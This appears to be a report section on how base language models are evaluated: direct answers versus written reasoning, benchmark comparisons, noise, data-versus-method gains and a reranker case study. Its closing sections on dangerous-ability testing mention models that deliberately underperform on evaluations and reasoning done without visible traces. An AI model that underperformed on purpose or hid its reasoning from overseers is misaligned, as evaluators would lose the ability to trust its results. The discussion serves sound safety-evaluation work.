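Some base-model evaluations include written reasoning as well as direct answers. In the OLMo 3 results, the model answers ARC and MMLU with letters, and HellaSwag uses cloze scoring. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) lists settings from OLMES, the software that the OLMo 3 team also used. In these settings, models write a chain of thought on GSM8K and on BBH, a set of 27 difficult reasoning tasks. The table's results for two base models come from the OLMo 3 team, on the assumption that the team used the same formats.

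| Test | Format | OLMo 3 32B | Apertus 70B | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Direct, cloze | 84.8% | 84.5% | 0.3 |
| ARC | Direct, letters | 94.7% | 90.7% | 4.0 |
| MMLU, humanities | Direct, letters | 78.3% | 74.1% | 4.2 |
| MMLU, science and maths | Direct, letters | 70.8% | 57.8% | 13.0 |
| GSM8K | Written reasoning | 80.6% | 63.0% | 17.6 |
| BBH | Written reasoning | 77.6% | 58.8% | 18.8 |

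A developer who looked only at HellaSwag would think the two models were equal. The gap is much wider on the tests with written reasoning, perhaps because OLMo 3's mid-training deliberately included instructions and examples of reasoning. This training data makes OLMo 3 a better starting point for a reasoning model, but its scores therefore reflect more than what it learned from ordinary text.

Published tables don't always show whether a model answered directly or wrote out its reasoning first. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which covers a Chinese model with public weights, lists the number of solved examples in the prompt for each test but not whether those examples contain reasoning. The base model scored 93.0% on GSM8K with eight examples, which almost certainly showed worked solutions. On HellaSwag, which was run without examples, the model more likely answered directly.

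MMLU-Pro scores are hard to compare because developers run the benchmark in different ways. *TuringLLM* (2026) lists MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and BBH as tested with a chain of thought, and MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag as tested without one. Ettinger and colleagues ran MMLU-Pro as a plain multiple-choice test. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 74.1% and OLMo 3's 49.7% may therefore come from different kinds of test, and the gap between them may not be a difference in knowledge. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA used a chain of thought to test its base models on GPQA.

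A finished model may write out its reasoning even when its reasoning mode is off. DeepSeek tested its finished V4 models in three modes, called Non-think, High and Max. Its standard maths prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, apparently in Non-think mode too. The Non-think maths scores are therefore probably not direct-answer scores.

### Comparing released base models

DeepSeek treats two base models as equal on a test if their scores are within 0.3 points. That margin is too small for several of the tests. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beat the larger V4-Pro on HumanEval by 79.4% to 76.8%, a difference of about four questions out of 164, but each score has a standard error of about 3 points. Even on GSM8K, with 1,319 questions, the standard error is about 0.7 points.

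The same comparison shows why one average can mislead. DeepSeek describes the two base models as performing on par, but on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, V4.1-Flash scored 42.3% and V4-Pro scored 55.2%. On DeepSeek's private documents, code and academic material, V4.1-Flash had the lower bits per byte in every category. It may predict that kind of text better but store fewer obscure facts, as one might expect from a model with about a third as many parameters in its main network.

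The prompt that gives the highest score also varies between models. *No Second Run* (2026), on a new base model with 30 billion parameters, reports that Gemma-4-26B-A4B was particularly sensitive to the prompt. The developers tried several setups and kept Gemma's highest score on each test. This probably inflated Gemma's scores slightly, but it was a sensible choice for developers comparing Gemma with their own model, because any lead their model still had is harder to dismiss as the result of poor prompts for Gemma.

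Developers can check their evaluation software by running a rival model through it. The developers of OPEN-1B, a small open model, did this with OLMo 2 1B and, according to *OPEN-1B* (2026), reproduced its published MMLU score of 26.9% exactly. This confirms that the software works as intended, but the test is still uninformative because 26.9% is barely above guessing. To save computing time, they had scored only the answer letters on MMLU. Cloze scoring, which uses the text of the answers, might have detected more knowledge.

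Evaluators can also measure how well models predict text published after their training. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) did this for 80 base models and compared the results with their MMLU scores for choosing the correct answer letter. Models that predicted new technical text better also tended to score higher on MMLU (a rank correlation of 0.88, with a 95% range of 0.78 to 0.94). Using new text largely removes the risk of memorised answers, but much of the correlation may come from larger models doing better on both measures.

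### Separating progress in data from progress in models

In September 2026, Patel and Han used quick tests to study how much of the progress in pretraining since 2019 came from better text and how much from better model designs and training methods. They chose a representative public collection of text and a representative training recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models using combinations of the two.

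They couldn't compare the models by loss on a fixed text, because the training text was one of the variables. A model trained on pages resembling the test text would predict it better without necessarily being more capable. Within each combination the training text stayed the same, so they used loss to choose the best model size. They compared the finished runs by average score on OLMES's ten fairly easy tests.

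They expressed each improvement as a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computation the older version needs to reach a score ÷ computation the newer version needs to reach it

At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, the multiplier was 12.0 for data and 3.7 for models. A model trained on the 2025 text could therefore reach the same score with about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ operations. Dividing 12.0 by 3.7 gives the main result, that better data contributed about 3.2 times as much as better models.

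Using OLMES scores instead of loss made the measurements noisier. At the largest budget, the GPT-NeoX recipe scored below the older GPT-2 recipe, although it had done better at smaller budgets and predicted held-out educational text better. Patel and Han suspect that noise in the OLMES scores explains this result. They trained at least three models for each point on their main curves, but only one for each combination in the full grid of years.

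The two multipliers also can't be multiplied together. If they were fully independent, the 2025 text and recipe together would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. Patel and Han measured both changes together and found a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. They describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88% of the variation in scores, but effects that add in test scores don't necessarily multiply in computation.

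More repetitions would reduce the noise, but they wouldn't make the ten tests more representative. Models trained on The Pile, which includes patents, legal opinions and medical papers, scored lower than those trained on the older OpenWebText, perhaps because OLMES mostly contains questions in everyday English. Newer collections may suit the tests better, because their creators often select text by predicting what will improve a model's performance. If they judged performance on similar questions, part of the 12.0 could come from choosing text that suits these tests. Patel and Han's result is good evidence that data mattered more for small models on these tests. It is much weaker evidence about large models, for which they think methods that make bigger training runs possible may matter more.

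### Project Greenhouse: when the longer prompt doesn't fit

Lin and colleagues asked MMLU-Pro questions directly because the usual prompts, which include worked reasoning, were too long for their base model. The model had 3.3 billion parameters and a context window of only 2,048 tokens. The researchers read the probabilities of the ten answer letters instead. The other two tests they used, CORE and ordinary MMLU, didn't require written reasoning.

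The model scored 17.8% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gets 10%, and 49.3% on MMLU. Lin and colleagues tested other small models in the same way, so the comparison was fair. The scores didn't measure how well the model could reason in writing, but the project didn't require that measurement. Its aim was to build a reranker, a program that moves the most relevant results to the top of a search list.

The finished reranker is itself a direct-answer system. It reads a query and a document, and its score is the difference between the raw scores (logits) it gives to "true" and "false" as the next word. Written reasoning doesn't necessarily improve reranking. Lin and colleagues cite results for two larger rerankers trained on the same data, one of which writes out its reasoning before giving a score. That one averaged 0.562 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.619 for the other.

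The base-model scores at first seemed useless for predicting which model would make the best reranker. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned several base models with the same settings:

| Base model | MMLU | Reranking, same settings | Reranking, lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | 49.3% | 0.641 | – |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 57.7% | 0.627 | 0.640 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 65.3% | 0.627 | 0.642 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 73.1% | 0.626 | – |

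The Greenhouse model had the lowest MMLU score but was initially the best reranker. However, the training loss of Gemma and MiniCPM had risen partway through, which suggested that their weights were changing too much at each step. With a lower learning rate, which makes these changes smaller, both matched the Greenhouse model on these searches, and MiniCPM beat it on a second group of searches by 0.551 to 0.544. MiniCPM's 16-point lead on MMLU thus came with very little advantage in reranking.

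### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

If a model reliably answers new questions correctly, with no clues in the options, it can answer questions of that kind under those conditions. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the test may not have brought it out.

Results for CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, give an extreme example. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, the base model Gemma 3 27B scored 12.4% when it had to write its answers and 95.8% on a multiple-choice version. Options make the task easier, but not by enough to explain that gap. Gemma 2 shows the same problem on written answers, where the 27B version scored 14.9% and the 9B version scored 71.5%. The two 27B models very probably understood the passages but gave their answers in a form that the marking program didn't accept.

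A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the quality of the test matters. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has some ability, and that a quick test will detect the ability 60% of the time if the model has it, while a model without it will pass by luck 2% of the time.

| Result | Chance that the model has the ability |
|---|---|
| Passes the quick test | 97% |
| Fails the quick test | 29% |
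| Fails a thorough test that detects the ability 95% of the time | 5% |

In this example, a model that passes the quick test almost certainly has the ability, but a model that fails quite possibly has it too. Better elicitation makes a failure stronger evidence that the ability is missing. A pass is convincing here only because lucky passes are so rare. It would be much weaker evidence if the model had memorised the questions or if they contained obvious clues.

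Agentic tests have the same asymmetry. Qin and colleagues note that base models often produce unusable output in ordinary agent software, which is designed for models that follow instructions. With adapted software, the best of six base models repaired 39% of the faults. Results still depended on the software used. Qwen3.5-9B repaired 22% of the faults with one program and 33% with another.

Success on one attempt doesn't establish reliability. Qwen3-30B repaired 24% of the faults at least once in eight attempts, but repaired none all eight times. This would be a poor result for an assistant that people rely on, but if the ability were dangerous, one success in eight could still matter because an attacker can keep trying.

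### Ruling out a dangerous ability

Safety evaluators face this problem when they want to conclude that a model can't do something harmful, such as help develop a weapon. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said its tests should approximate the full ability an attacker could extract from a model. This means using the most capable settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best available software for running it as an agent. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, similarly expects developers to use state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's abilities and to guard against models that deliberately underperform.

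The evaluator METR has advised testers to examine why a model failed. A failure is weak evidence of a real limit if the model misused a tool or gave up early, because a little more training or better software might fix the problem. It is stronger evidence if the model repeatedly misunderstood the central scientific problem despite good tools and several attempts.

A direct-answer test removes most of the help that these approaches call for, so a low score can't rule out a dangerous ability. This is especially true of a base model, because post-training may make its knowledge much easier to use. A high score can still be a useful early warning. If a base model correctly answers new, specialised questions about a dangerous subject, its developer has good reason to prepare fuller tests before post-training ends.

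A reasoning-off test is the natural choice for one safety question: what can a model work out without leaving any reasoning for people to read? A tester who wants an upper limit on this ability should still try adding filler text, repeating the question and giving the model some practice with the format, since the first two have raised several models' direct-answer scores.

### Matching the test to the decision

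| Decision | Suitable quick test | Check it needs | When to use reasoning or agentic evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing training text with small models | Bits per byte on correct answers, averaged over similar tests | Repeat the comparison with larger models and reserved tests | Before the final choice, if the text is meant to improve reasoning or agents |
| Catching a broken run | Loss, plus a few easy questions | Run the test software on a model with known scores | Rarely |
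| Choosing between checkpoints | The same questions and format each time | Compare the difference with normal fluctuation | After a stage that adds reasoning or agent records |
| Comparing released base models | Cloze for weak models, letters for strong ones | Same software, new questions, and a run without the questions | When users will need written reasoning or tools |
| Separating the effects of data and methods | Easy questions that small models can answer | Several training runs and more than one kind of test | When the conclusion concerns finished models |
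| Choosing a model for ranking or classifying | The actual task, answered directly | Tune the training settings for each model | Only if the product could use reasoning |
| Choosing a base model for an agent | Questions made from agent tasks, or loss on new code | Give the candidates the same brief post-training | Always, before the final choice |
| Measuring what a model can do without visible reasoning | New questions with reasoning off | Check for hidden reasoning, and try filler and repetition | To compare this with the model's full ability |
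| Ruling out a dangerous ability | None; a high score is only a warning | Investigate the causes of failures | Always, with the strongest practical elicitation |
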